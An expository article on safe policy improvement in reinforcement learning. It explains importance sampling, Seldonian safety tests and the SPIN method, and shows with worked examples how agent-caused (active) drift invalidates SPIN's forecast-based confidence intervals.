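# Safe policy improvement when the deployed policy changes its environment

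## Safe policy improvement and forecasts of future performance

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a system should make a series of decisions when each can bring a reward or a loss. The problem arises when someone proposes a new decision rule for a system already in use, such as a program that sets insulin doses or chooses which offers to show on a website. The new rule may be worse than the old one, and finding that out by running it could cost money or hurt a patient. A safe policy improvement method therefore replaces the old rule only if existing data show, at a confidence level the operator set in advance, that the new rule will do no worse. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) is slightly stricter and requires evidence that the new rule outperforms the old one.

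Past data can support a claim about a policy's future performance only if the future resembles the past in some known way. Most methods assume that the environment does not change. Others allow it to change over time and forecast those changes, which becomes a problem when the policy's own decisions cause them.

### Episodes, policies and returns

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward rule. Both rules may involve chance, but they depend only on the current state and action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and a trajectory is the record of its states, actions and rewards. In the marketing problem in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues, 2017),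 each visitor to a company's website is one episode. The state is what the company knows about the visitor, the action is the choice of promotion, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

A policy, π, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. The return G of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy's performance, J(π), is its expected return, which is the average of G over all possible chance outcomes. On the website, if a visit involves one promotion, J(π) is the click rate that π would achieve.

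The safe policy is the one already in place, and the candidate policy is its proposed replacement. Safe policy improvement requires a statement about J for the candidate before it has run.

### Importance sampling

Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's performance from data that other policies collected. Its basic tool is importance sampling, which reweights the logged results to represent those of the policy being evaluated.

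For example, a website might show each visitor one of two promotions, A or B. The logging policy β, which was running when the data were collected, showed A to 80% of visitors and B to 20%. Out of 1,000 visitors, 800 saw A and 80 clicked, while 200 saw B and 60 clicked, so the logged click rate is 14%. The candidate policy would show each promotion half the time, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as often as β for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as often for B. Multiplying each click by its factor gives 80 × 0.625 + 60 × 2.5 = 200 clicks per 1,000 visitors, or 20%. This matches the direct calculation, in which half the visitors see A and click at 10% and half see B and click at 30%.

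When an episode contains several decisions, the factors multiply. The importance ratio of an episode is

$$\rho = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(A_t \mid S_t)}{\beta(A_t \mid S_t)},$$

where $S_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and action at step t, and ρG is an estimate of J(π). The estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average over many possible data sets. A single data set can be far off, however. Ten actions in a row with a ratio of 2.5 give the episode a weight of about 9,500, and one lucky episode can then swamp all the others. The method also needs β to have tried everything that the candidate might do. If the logging policy had never shown B, no reweighting of the log could reveal how visitors respond to B.

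### The safety test

A good estimate may be luck, so a safe method uses a lower confidence bound, which is a number computed from the data that lies below the true J with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm based on such bounds. The user sets a performance floor and α, and the algorithm returns a policy whose true performance is below the floor with probability at most α. One version uses a concentration inequality, which requires no false assumptions but is very cautious. In a test on artificial data with the skewed distribution typical of importance sampling, its 95% bound never failed in 100,000 trials, although a 5% failure rate would have been acceptable. Versions based on Student's t-test or on resampling the data give tighter bounds, but their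 error rate is only approximately α.

The bound may not hold if the same data are used both to select the candidate and to test it. Suppose the search considers only two policies and tests both on all the data. Each test can wrongly pass a bad policy with probability α, so the chance of at least one wrong pass can be as large as 2α. A real search considers far more policies, and the best score among them is likely to be partly due to chance. The 2015 algorithm therefore uses a fifth of the trajectories to select a single candidate and the remaining four fifths to test it.

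Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, turned this scheme into a general framework. They called it Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. A Seldonian algorithm a takes data D and returns a solution a(D) such that

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where g measures some undesirable behaviour and a positive value means that the behaviour is present. Safe policy improvement is the case in which g is the performance of the safe policy minus that of the returned policy. The algorithm searches for a candidate on one part of the data, puts it through the safety test on the other part, and returns it only if it passes. Otherwise the output is "no solution found" and the safe policy stays.

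In a simulation of insulin dosing, Thomas and colleagues used a measure of low blood sugar as g. Across 200 trials, their Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more prevalent, while an ordinary learning algorithm with only a penalty for low blood sugar often did. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same split and test to language models, using the expected harmfulness of their responses as g.

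The probability in the guarantee refers to the random data and one run of the algorithm, so the risk of accepting a bad policy can grow over repeated runs. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of ever accepting a bad policy over repeated rounds was at most 2α, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to mα for m rounds. With α = 0.05, that bound reaches 100% after twenty rounds, though Thomas adds that it may not be tight. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one that another algorithm has already trained.

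These methods assume that past episodes come from the same MDP that the candidate policy will face. Thomas and colleagues warned in 2015 that their guarantees are only approximate when this assumption is false, and noted that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day for this reason.

### From averages to forecasts

In a nonstationary MDP, the transition and reward rules can differ from one episode to the next, so the expected return of a policy π depends on the episode i and is written J(π, i). If J(π, i) falls steadily as i increases, the average return over past episodes overestimates current performance. Collecting more episodes doesn't remove this error, because the average still includes earlier episodes in which performance was higher.

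The 2017 marketing paper by Thomas and colleagues, the forerunner of the methods described here, treated the problem as time-series prediction. They computed an off-policy estimate for every past episode and used a standard forecasting model (ARIMA) to predict the next estimate in the sequence. They had reason to think drift mattered, because in three years of data from one company's website, the rate of orders per visit differed clearly between the first 500 days and the next 500. On a simulated car whose acceleration weakens with wear, the forecast's typical error was 17.2, against 68.2 for plain averaging. On the company data set with the strongest drift, the forecast roughly halved the error, and where there was little drift the two methods did equally well. However, these point forecasts come with no confidence bound, so a safety test cannot rely on them.

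### SPIN, step by step

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, supplied the missing bound. Their method, SPIN, is a Seldonian algorithm whose safety test concerns a future episode. If k episodes have passed and the new policy is to run δ episodes later, the goal is

$$\Pr\big(J(\mathrm{alg}(D),\,k+\delta) \;\ge\; J(\pi^{\mathrm{safe}},\,k+\delta)\big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha,$$

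where alg(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns from data D, and $\pi^{\mathrm{safe}}$ is the safe policy.

If the environment can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can do better than keep the safe policy, so some regularity must be assumed. A common choice is to limit how much the transition and reward rules can change per episode. Chandak and colleagues show that this constrains performance very little. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, performance lies between −100 and 100. When the transition probabilities in each state shift by a total of 0.001 per episode, their bound still allows performance to change by 9.9 per episode, so after about twenty episodes it allows any value in that range. The bound is tight, since they construct a process that attains it. They therefore assume directly that the performance J of every policy follows a smooth curve over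 time.

SPIN begins by asking how the candidate would have done in each past episode. For episode i it computes

$$\hat J(\pi,i) = \sum_{t} \left(\prod_{l \le t} \frac{\pi(A_{i,l}\mid S_{i,l})}{\beta_i(A_{i,l}\mid S_{i,l})}\right)\gamma^{t} R_{i,t},$$

where $R_{i,t}$ is the reward at step t and $\beta_i$ is the policy that ran in that episode. This is a refinement of the importance sampling above: each reward carries only the ratios of the actions that came before it or with it, since later actions cannot have influenced it.

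The result is a series of k estimates, one per episode. SPIN fits a curve to them by least squares. The curve is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the episode number, usually sines and cosines, and can follow a wide range of trends. The forecast is the curve's value at episode k + δ.

For example, if the estimates for three past episodes are 10, 12 and 14, and the curve is a straight line, the forecast for the fourth episode is 16. Least squares computes this as −2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 12 + 4/3 × 14, a weighted sum of the past estimates whose weights depend only on the episode numbers. The oldest estimate has a negative weight, so the worse the candidate would have done at the start, the steeper the line and the higher the forecast.

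SPIN uses the wild bootstrap to put an interval around the forecast. It randomly flips the signs of the regression errors, refits the curve to each altered series, and computes the interval from the spread of the resulting forecasts.

The safety test needs two such intervals because the future performance of both the candidate and the safe policy is unknown. SPIN computes a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the safe policy, each with an error rate of α/2, and deploys the candidate only if its lower bound is above the safe policy's upper bound. If both bounds hold, a candidate that passes the test is better than the safe policy in that episode, and the chance that at least one bound fails is at most α. As in the stationary case, SPIN uses one part of the data to search for the policy with the highest lower bound and another part to run the test.

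The selected policy then runs and produces the next batch of data. Because this policy becomes the logging policy for the next round, SPIN adds a small bonus for randomness during the search to keep later importance ratios from becoming very large. It also reuses old test data in later tests. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are therefore not fully independent, and accept the resulting error to get narrower intervals.

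### What SPIN guarantees

The theorem behind SPIN concerns coverage, the probability that a confidence interval contains the quantity it is meant to contain. Writing $C_k$ for the interval that SPIN computes from k episodes, it states that

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi, k+\delta) \in C_k\big) \to 1-\alpha \quad \text{as } k \to \infty,$$

provided that the curve consists of sines and cosines and that three assumptions hold:

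- **Fixed trend plus independent noise.** The performance of each policy in episode i is φ(i)w + ξ_i. Here φ(i) lists the values of the fixed functions at episode i, w is a set of weights that may differ between policies but never changes over time, and the ξ_i are independent noise terms with mean zero.
- **Independent trajectories.** What happens by chance in one episode carries no information about the chance events in another.
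- **Full support.** Every logging policy gave every action in every state a probability above some positive constant.

The theorem is weaker than the stated goal because it guarantees the right error rate only in the limit of infinite data. For any finite number of episodes, the true rate may exceed α. The assumption about the trend is also restrictive. It rules out sudden breaks, such as damage to a robot, and it requires performance to follow one global pattern, such as a cycle, because the number of functions in φ stays fixed as the number of episodes grows without limit. A method that assumes no drift is the special case in which the trend is a horizontal line.

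Extrapolation has critics even when the agent does not cause the drift. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) argues that the earlier method from Chandak's group, which SPIN uses for its forecast, has a large bias because a simple regression on the period number can hardly learn a trend that holds in the future. The paper's own estimator gives weight only to past data that share a feature with the target date, such as the day of the week or the season. It aims for a small average error and offers no safety test.

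### Results in simulation

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which a user's interest in each product varies seasonally. The safe policy was nearly optimal for the first episode, as if an expert had set it up. They varied the speed of the drift and averaged over 1,000 settings of the algorithms' parameters, including many in which SPIN's curve could not match the true trend exactly. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method broke the safety constraint, compared with a target error rate of 5%.

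| Speed of drift | SPIN | Safety test that assumes no drift | Forecast without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 19.8 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 15.3 | 40.2 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 11.9 | 38.6 |

SPIN stays close to the target and slightly overshoots it at the higher speeds, which the theorem does not exclude. The test that assumes no drift does worst when drift is slow, because its intervals are then narrow but centred on the wrong value. When drift is fast, the estimates are so noisy that this test rarely finds enough evidence for a change, so the safe policy stays in place. The last column shows how much depends on having a safety test, since forecasting alone led to a worse policy in well over a third of cases whenever there was drift.

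Guarding against drift reduces the gains when there is no drift. At speed 0, the no-drift test improved on the safe policy by 0.85 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.62 for SPIN. At speed 1, the no-drift test improved on it by 0.12 and SPIN by 0.28. A second simulation modelled insulin dosing for a patient whose metabolism oscillates, where the performance curves may not fit SPIN's assumption. Both methods improved by about the same amount, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near the target.

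In both simulations, the drift follows a schedule that the policy cannot influence. This matches the scope of SPIN, which Chandak and colleagues limit to smooth changes in performance and to drift that past actions do not affect. But the 2017 definition of a nonstationary MDP had already allowed actions to change later episodes.

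## Drift from outside and drift the agent causes

An agent's actions can change later episodes only if something carries their effect from one episode to the next, such as a worn motor or a customer who has grown tired of an offer. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2022) formalize this in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-stationary Environments* by treating the agent's working life as a sequence of environments, one per episode, each of which can depend on what happened in the one before it.

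### The transition between environments

In episode i the agent faces an environment $M_i$. Chandak and colleagues let each environment be a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that may leave out part of the state. The sets of states, actions and observations stay the same throughout. The transition rule, the reward rule, the observation rule and the distribution of starting states can all differ between episodes. The interaction $H_i$ is the record of the observations, actions and rewards in episode i. The next environment then follows a transition function of its own:

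$$\mathcal{T}(m,h,m') = \Pr\big(M_{i+1}=m' \mid M_i=m,\ H_i=h\big).$$

Nonstationarity is passive when the environment changes but h has no influence on the change. For any current environment m, any next environment m′ and any two interactions h and h̃ that could occur, this means

$$\mathcal{T}(m,h,m') = \mathcal{T}(m,\tilde h,m').$$

When drift comes only from outside, the next environment may depend on the current one and may be very different from it, but the agent's actions don't change the probabilities. Nonstationarity is active when the agent's past interactions cause the changes, and hybrid when external causes also contribute. We can tell directly from the function T whether h affects the next environment. To distinguish a purely active case from a hybrid one, we also need to know whether the environment would stay the same without the agent's influence.

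T depends on the whole interaction h because an effect can build up over an episode. In one of the paper's simulations, a car loses acceleration after each episode in proportion to its average speed during that episode, and no single action determines that average.

The performance J(π, i) of a policy π in episode i depends on which policies ran earlier under active drift, but not under passive drift. For example, under active drift, a robot's expected return from walking on day 50 has no single value until we specify what the robot did on the first 49 days.

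The terms passive, active and hybrid come from *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that must keep learning as their tasks change. The survey classifies nonstationary problems by scope (which parts of the problem change) and driver (what causes the change). A driver can be stationary, passive, active or hybrid. With a stationary driver, the agent meets many different tasks, all drawn from one fixed distribution that it cannot influence. If z is the current task, a passive driver gives the next task z′ with probability p(z′|z), and an active driver gives it with probability p(z′|s, a, z), where s and a are the agent's state and action. Chandak and colleagues replace s and a with a whole episode.

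Khetarpal and colleagues found that a clear majority of experiments in the field assumed passive change, although hybrid change seemed to them the most representative of many real applications. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt to recent experience without retraining, classifies problems by what changes, when it changes and what evidence the agent has of it, but not by what causes the change. "Active" and "passive" can also describe algorithms. In *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025), an active algorithm tries to detect changes and a passive one adapts without detecting them, whatever caused the changes.

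### A robot that walks or runs

Chandak and colleagues use a toy example in which a robot does one task a day. It earns 8 if it walks and 10 if it runs, because running finishes the task sooner. Running also wears out the motors, which reduces the later returns from both walking and running by a small factor.

The paper does not specify the factor, so suppose that each day of running cuts all later returns by 1%. Each day is an episode, and the number of days the robot has already run, w, is enough to identify the environment. Running earns 10 × 0.99^w and walking earns 8 × 0.99^w. A day of running raises w by one and a day of walking leaves it unchanged, so the drift is purely active. The table compares a robot that always runs with one that always walks.

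| Day | Return from running that day | Total so far, always running | Total so far, always walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.0 | 8 |
| 23 | 8.02 | 206.4 | 184 |
| 24 | 7.94 | 214.3 | 192 |
| 47 | 6.30 | 376.5 | 376 |
| 48 | 6.24 | 382.7 | 384 |
| 100 | 3.70 | 634.0 | 800 |

After 23 days, the runner earns less than 8 a day. Its cumulative lead is gone by day 48, and over 100 days it earns about 634, compared with 800 at a steady 8 a day.

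Yet on any given day, running earns more than walking. After 100 days of running, the robot could earn 3.66 by running once more and only 2.93 by walking. Chandak and colleagues point out that a method built for passive drift would treat the damage as caused by external factors, select running every day, and so make the damage worse.

That preference would be correct if the cause were external. Suppose rust cuts returns by 1% a day whether the robot walks or runs. Running for 100 days still earns 634, but walking now earns only 507. The runner's returns are the same whether rust or running causes the decline, but the better policy is different. If running caused wear and rust did damage too, the drift would be hybrid.

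The order of the actions also matters. With 100 days to go, the best plan is to walk for 77 days and then run for 23, which earns about 822 because the wear comes too late to reduce the total much. Running for 23 days and then walking for 77 earns about 695.

### What carries the effect between episodes

A real robot's past actions affect its later performance through the condition of its motors. Chandak and colleagues note that motors also corrode naturally, so wear in practice is likely to be hybrid, caused partly by use and partly by outside conditions. Their simulation of air ambulances in a conflict zone deliberately includes both kinds of change. The arrival rate of urgent calls rises and falls whatever the dispatcher does, and each ambulance takes longer to complete its missions the more the dispatcher has used it.

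In health care, a treatment policy changes its environment by changing the health of the people treated. A policy learned from decades of records will be used on a population that earlier treatments helped to shape, and hospitals and other infrastructure will have changed for unrelated reasons. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) gives a clearer example, in which a patient becomes more resistant to antibiotics and a treatment that worked at first becomes less effective.

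Not all drift in medicine is active, however. In the insulin simulation, for instance, the patient's metabolism oscillates whatever the dose.

A recommender system can affect later episodes by changing its users' memories and tastes. Someone who hears the same genre of music repeatedly may get bored with it. On social media, users' partisan leanings can shift both because of political events, which are external, and because the agent's earlier recommendations confirmed what they already believed. This effect occurs only if users return or influence others. If every visitor to the marketing website were new and had no contact with previous visitors, the choice of promotion could not affect the next episode through the visitors, although their interests might still drift for other reasons.

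### Change within an episode

Actions change the state in any MDP, but this alone does not make the MDP nonstationary. A car that accelerates up a hill is in a new position, but the rule that determines its next position from its current position and the force applied has not changed. Nothing carries over to the next episode if the car starts at the bottom again under the same rules, but something does if the engine is weaker than before.

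Whether an effect counts as a change in the environment can depend on where one episode ends and the next begins. Suppose a robot drains its battery during the day and recharges it fully overnight. If each episode lasts one day, the charge level is an ordinary part of the state and is restored before the next episode. A gradual loss of battery capacity carries over to later episodes, so it changes the environment. An incomplete recharge does too, because the distribution of starting states is part of what defines $M_i$, and a robot that begins the day half charged is starting from a different distribution.

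### The whole history as one long episode

This dependence on episode boundaries leads to an objection that Chandak and colleagues raise themselves. We could chain all the interactions into one episode of a "mega" POMDP that contains every possible environment. Its rules never change, because the current environment is a hidden part of the state. For the robot, we would add the wear w to the state and treat the 100 days as one episode. The plan to walk first and run at the end would then solve an ordinary stationary problem.

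The objection is mathematically correct. Khetarpal and colleagues state more generally that any MDP with changing transition and reward rules is equivalent to a stationary POMDP whose state includes time as an unobserved component. The difficulty is getting evidence, because off-policy evaluation needs some form of repetition in the data. With resets, an operator can collect many independent episodes from the same distribution of starting states. Without resets, existing methods rely on ergodicity, which implies that one long run can always return to every state, so averages over the run converge.

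Public health has a single history that nobody can restart, and past years do not come back. The robot has the same problem on a small scale, because w can rise but never fall. Chandak and colleagues add that evaluation methods for a single long run assume that the data come from a steady state and that the agent can see the true state, but motor wear or a user's interests may be hidden. Importance sampling does not solve the problem for the long episode either, because it would have only one return to use, weighted by the product of the ratios for every action in the history.

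Cutting the history into episodes gives many fragments to learn from, but they are useful only with an assumption about how they are linked. Chandak and colleagues assume that the environment may change but the way it changes stays fixed, and their estimator, OPEN, depends on this. This assumption replaces those of resets and ergodicity, and it may also be false in a given application.

The objection does show that "nonstationary" describes how we set up a problem as much as the problem itself. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) proposes that two problems should get the same label if an agent's experiences of them are indistinguishable. The robot's experience is the same whether we count it as 100 episodes or one. Choosing between the two descriptions can't by itself make evaluation easier, and an operator should choose the one whose assumptions are easier to defend.

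### Opponents who adapt

An opponent can respond to the agent's every move within a game without causing active drift. Khetarpal and colleagues explain that if the other players follow fixed policies, we can average over their moves and include them in the transition and reward rules. The agent then faces a stationary environment.

Drift begins when the opponent's policy changes. The drift is passive if the opponent takes lessons between games and improves at the same rate whatever the agent plays, and active if the opponent studies the agent's past games and adjusts. If the opponent does both, the drift is hybrid. Khetarpal and colleagues classify systems of several learning agents as hybrid because each agent can influence some, but not all, of the changes in the others. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives agents a way to model this influence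 in what it calls an active Markov game.

Chandak and colleagues distinguish their problem from games. Researchers who study games often look for an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and usually assume that everything except the players is fixed. If the environment changes too, there may be no fixed equilibrium.

An adaptive opponent also undermines regret, a common measure of a learner's success. Standard regret compares what the learner earned with what the best single action would have earned against the same sequence of rewards. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this comparison becomes inadequate once the opponent adapts to the learner's actions, because a different choice would have led to a different sequence. Their alternative, policy regret, accounts for the opponent's reactions.

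The robot earned 634 by running for 100 days. Walking would have earned 507 on those same days with the motors in the same condition, so the robot has no regret by the standard measure. But if it had walked from the start, it would have earned 800, so its policy regret relative to walking is 166.

Arora and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an average policy regret per round that shrinks to zero against an adaptive opponent with unlimited memory. Such guarantees are possible if the opponent's memory covers only a bounded number of past rounds. The robot's motors have unlimited memory in this sense, because the wear from the first day of running is permanent.

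### Targets that move because the learner is learning

In deep reinforcement learning, "nonstationary" often describes changes caused by training itself, which occur even when the environment stays fixed. Many methods train a neural network to predict future reward, using as the target the reward just received plus the network's own estimate of what will follow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this target, which changes whenever the estimate does, with a label such as "cat", which stays the same as an image classifier improves. According to *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an updated policy also visits different states, and the true value of each state changes because the agent will act differently from there on.

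All of this can happen while the environment stays the same. We can check this by holding one policy fixed and comparing its performance J across episodes. If only the learner changes, that policy has the same J at the end of training as at the start, and data from old episodes remain valid evidence about it.

Chandak and colleagues therefore treat these effects as artifacts of the learning algorithm. They treat exploration bonuses, the extra rewards a learner gives itself for trying unfamiliar actions, the same way. Khetarpal and colleagues use the term "active nonstationarity" more broadly, to include curiosity and agents that set their own goals. The narrower meaning is the relevant one for safe policy improvement because the safety test compares the performance of two given policies, and an exploration bonus changes neither.

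### Rotting bandits

The simplest problems with active drift are bandits, in which each episode is a single decision. The agent chooses ("pulls") one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) studies the case in which an arm's expected reward falls each time the agent pulls it. Its examples include an advertisement that loses its effect on a user who has seen it often, and crowdsourcing workers who become bored with a task. In terms of the function T, the environment m is the number of past pulls of each arm, and h is the latest pull.

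Levine and colleagues prove that the best policy is greedy, meaning it always pulls the arm with the highest expected reward at that moment. The same rule does badly in the robot example because running also makes walking less rewarding, whereas pulling an arm in a rotting bandit reduces only that arm's reward. If running reduced only the returns from running, a greedy robot would run for 23 days, switch to walking, and earn 822 over 100 days. In the original example, it runs every day and earns 634. Active drift is therefore a reason to avoid the action that is best today only if that action also makes the alternatives less rewarding.

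*Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (Genalti, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) studies such spillovers by connecting the arms in a graph. Pulling an arm changes its own expected reward and those of its neighbours, as when advertising one product may also raise sales of products that go with it. If no arms are connected, each arm changes only when the agent pulls it, which researchers call a rested bandit. If every arm is connected to every other, all of them change in every round whatever the agent does. This is a restless bandit, and its drift is passive. For graphs between these two extremes, finding the best sequence of pulls is NP-hard even if the agent knows the graph and every reward curve in advance, so no efficient general method is known. The robot doesn't quite fit this model, because every pull in the model changes at least the arm pulled, while walking causes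 no wear.

The greedy rule is also the best policy for restless bandits, where the agent's choices have no effect on later rewards. It can fail when a problem contains one arm of each kind. Suppose there are 100 rounds, and arm A gives a reward of 1 for each of its first 50 pulls and nothing afterwards. Arm B gives 0.5 in each of the first 50 rounds and then nothing, whether or not the agent has pulled it. A greedy agent pulls A for the first 50 rounds and ends with a total of 50, because neither arm gives any reward after that. An agent that pulls B for the first 50 rounds and A for the last 50 ends with 75.

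Seznec and colleagues prove that the greedy rule can lose at least a quarter of a point per round in this way, with rewards between 0 and 1, even when it is given the exact current reward of each arm. Every learning method loses at least an eighth of a point per round in some case with one rested and one restless arm, because it cannot predict whether A will run out and so whether B is worth taking while it lasts. But their own algorithm comes close to the best achievable results when all the arms are rested or all are restless, and it does not need information about which case applies.

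## Why a forecast from past performance loses its guarantee

SPIN forecasts a candidate policy's performance from estimates of how well it would have done in each past episode. When an agent's actions change its environment, those episodes took place in environments partly shaped by other policies. Once deployed, the candidate changes the environment differently, and its performance can depart from the trend that SPIN fitted. The true performance may then fall outside SPIN's confidence interval far more often than the confidence level allows, and collecting more data makes this worse.

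### The argument premise by premise

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. SPIN's interval is valid if one function of time describes the candidate's performance in every episode, from the first in the data to the one that SPIN forecasts.
2. Under active drift, the candidate's performance in a future episode depends on which policy runs in the meantime.
3. The candidate acts differently from the logging policies, in ways that affect the drift.
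4. The interval therefore covers the candidate's performance in the environment that the logging policies would have produced, and the candidate will face a different one.

The first premise is SPIN's assumption of a fixed trend. Chandak and colleagues make that assumption for episodes 1 to k + δ, where k is the latest past episode and δ is how far ahead the forecast reaches. The data cover only the first k episodes, so SPIN relies on the trend continuing for the rest.

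The second premise follows from the definition of active drift. Let J(π, k+δ | β) be the performance of the candidate π in episode k+δ if the logging policy β runs until then, and let J(π, k+δ | π) be its performance if π itself runs until then. The two are equal under passive drift but can differ under active drift, and an operator who deploys π will get J(π, k+δ | π).

The third premise is usually true, because a candidate that acted exactly like the safe policy could not improve on it. But the difference has to affect the drift. For example, a robot that takes a new route at the same speed may wear out its motors no faster than before.

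Importance sampling evaluates one policy with another policy's data, but it doesn't correct for how the logging policy β changed the environment. The ratios for episode i reweight only the actions within that episode. The result estimates what π would have earned if it had replaced β for that episode alone, in an environment $M_i$ that β's earlier actions had produced. Chandak and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that the changes between one environment and the next come from running the logging policy, so the trend in the estimates reflects that policy's effects. When SPIN extends the trend to episode k + δ, it estimates J(π, k+δ | β), which is how π would do if β ran for another δ − 1 episodes and π then took over for one.

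Suppose the robot from the earlier example has walked on 95 of its first 100 days and run on 5, and each day of running cuts all later returns by 1%. The return from running has fallen from 10 to 9.51. If this trend continues for another 100 days, running will earn about 9.0 a day, compared with about 7.3 for the existing policy of mostly walking, so running looks clearly better. But if the robot runs on each of those 100 days, its return from running will fall to 3.48. The forecast of 9.0 is correct for a robot that keeps walking on most days and then runs for one day.

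### The next episode

The forecast for the next episode does not have this problem. If δ = 1, there are no episodes in between in which a policy could change the environment, so $M_{k+1}$ is fixed before the candidate takes its first action. The robot's return from running tomorrow depends only on the wear its motors have today.

This exception has limited practical use, because operators rarely deploy a policy for a single episode. To save computation, SPIN can run each policy for a batch of δ episodes before the next update. Its safety test then uses the average forecast over the batch, in which only the first episode is free of the error.

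The interval can also be too narrow for the next episode if trajectories depend on one another. SPIN's theorem assumes that they are independent, but Chandak and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that nonstationarity can make successive interactions dependent. For example, a robot that runs on about one day in twenty, chosen at random, might run three times in its first week. Its motors would then be more worn in every later week, so its performance would stay below the expected trend. SPIN's bootstrap flips the sign of each day's error separately, so it does not reproduce errors that persist like this.

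### The size of the error

A linear model shows how fast the error grows. Suppose the candidate's performance changes by $b_\beta$ for each episode in which the logging policy runs and by $b_\pi$ for each episode in which the candidate runs. Both numbers describe what the candidate would earn, and only the policy causing the wear differs. The candidate takes over in episode k + 1. After it has run for h episodes, the forecast minus the truth is

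$$\big[J(\pi,k+1)+h\,b_\beta\big]-\big[J(\pi,k+1)+h\,b_\pi\big]=h\,(b_\beta-b_\pi).$$

The error is the number of episodes under the candidate times the difference in drift per episode. If rust or some other external cause also changes performance by a constant amount c per episode, c is part of both $b_\beta$ and $b_\pi$, so it cancels in the difference. In this model, the forecast therefore accounts for external drift correctly, and its error comes only from drift that depends on the policy.

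For a batch of δ episodes, h runs from 0 to δ − 1, so the average error is (δ − 1)/2 times the difference in drift. Testing the batch average instead of the last episode roughly halves the error, but the error still grows in proportion to the batch length.

Drift need not be linear. In the 2022 paper, Chandak and colleagues simulated the robot under a logging policy that mostly made it walk and an evaluated policy that made it run more often. The evaluated policy's performance declined slowly for 2,000 episodes while the logging policy was deployed, then faster once the evaluated policy replaced it.

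Chandak and colleagues also compared forecasting methods on the robot and on their simulations of a car and air ambulances. A method that fits a curve to past performance, as SPIN does, captured the changes better than one that ignored drift, but worse than their own estimator, which accounts for the effects of actions. This is only partial evidence for the argument, because the curve-fitting method also did worse than their estimator in the insulin simulation, where all the drift was external. They attribute that result to the method's sensitivity to its settings, which could also explain some of its errors in the other simulations.

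### Why more data makes it worse

For illustration, suppose the difference in drift, $b_\beta - b_\pi$, is 0.01 per episode. In the robot example, this is roughly the difference if the candidate ran on one more day in ten than the logging policy. After 100 episodes under the candidate, the forecast is too high by 100 × 0.01 = 1.

Suppose also that each past estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation σ of 2, and that the forecast comes from a straight line fitted to k past episodes. The standard error of the forecast is

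$$s=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}+\frac{12\,\big(h+\frac{k+1}{2}\big)^2}{k\,(k^2-1)}},$$

and the nominal 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96s. If the forecast is too high by e on average, the interval contains the truth with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(1.96-\frac{e}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-1.96-\frac{e}{s}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With no error, this is 95%. With e = 1 and h = 100, it depends on the number of past episodes as follows.

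| Past episodes | Standard error of forecast | Half-width of 95% interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 2.08 | 84% |
| 200 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 400 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 5% |
| 1,600 | 0.11 | 0.21 | almost 0% |

More data reduces the noise in the forecast but leaves the error of 1 unchanged, because every additional past episode also took place under the logging policy. The interval therefore shrinks around the wrong number. With 200 episodes, its half-width is about equal to the error, so it contains the true value about half the time.

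SPIN's theorem still holds for J(π, k+δ | β), the quantity that the data describe. As k increases, the interval's coverage of that quantity approaches 95%, but its coverage of J(π, k+δ | π) approaches zero.

In nearly all the misses in this example, the lower end of the interval is above the candidate's true performance, which is the dangerous kind of error. This happens about 15% of the time with 100 episodes, instead of the intended 2.5%, and about 95% of the time with 400 episodes.

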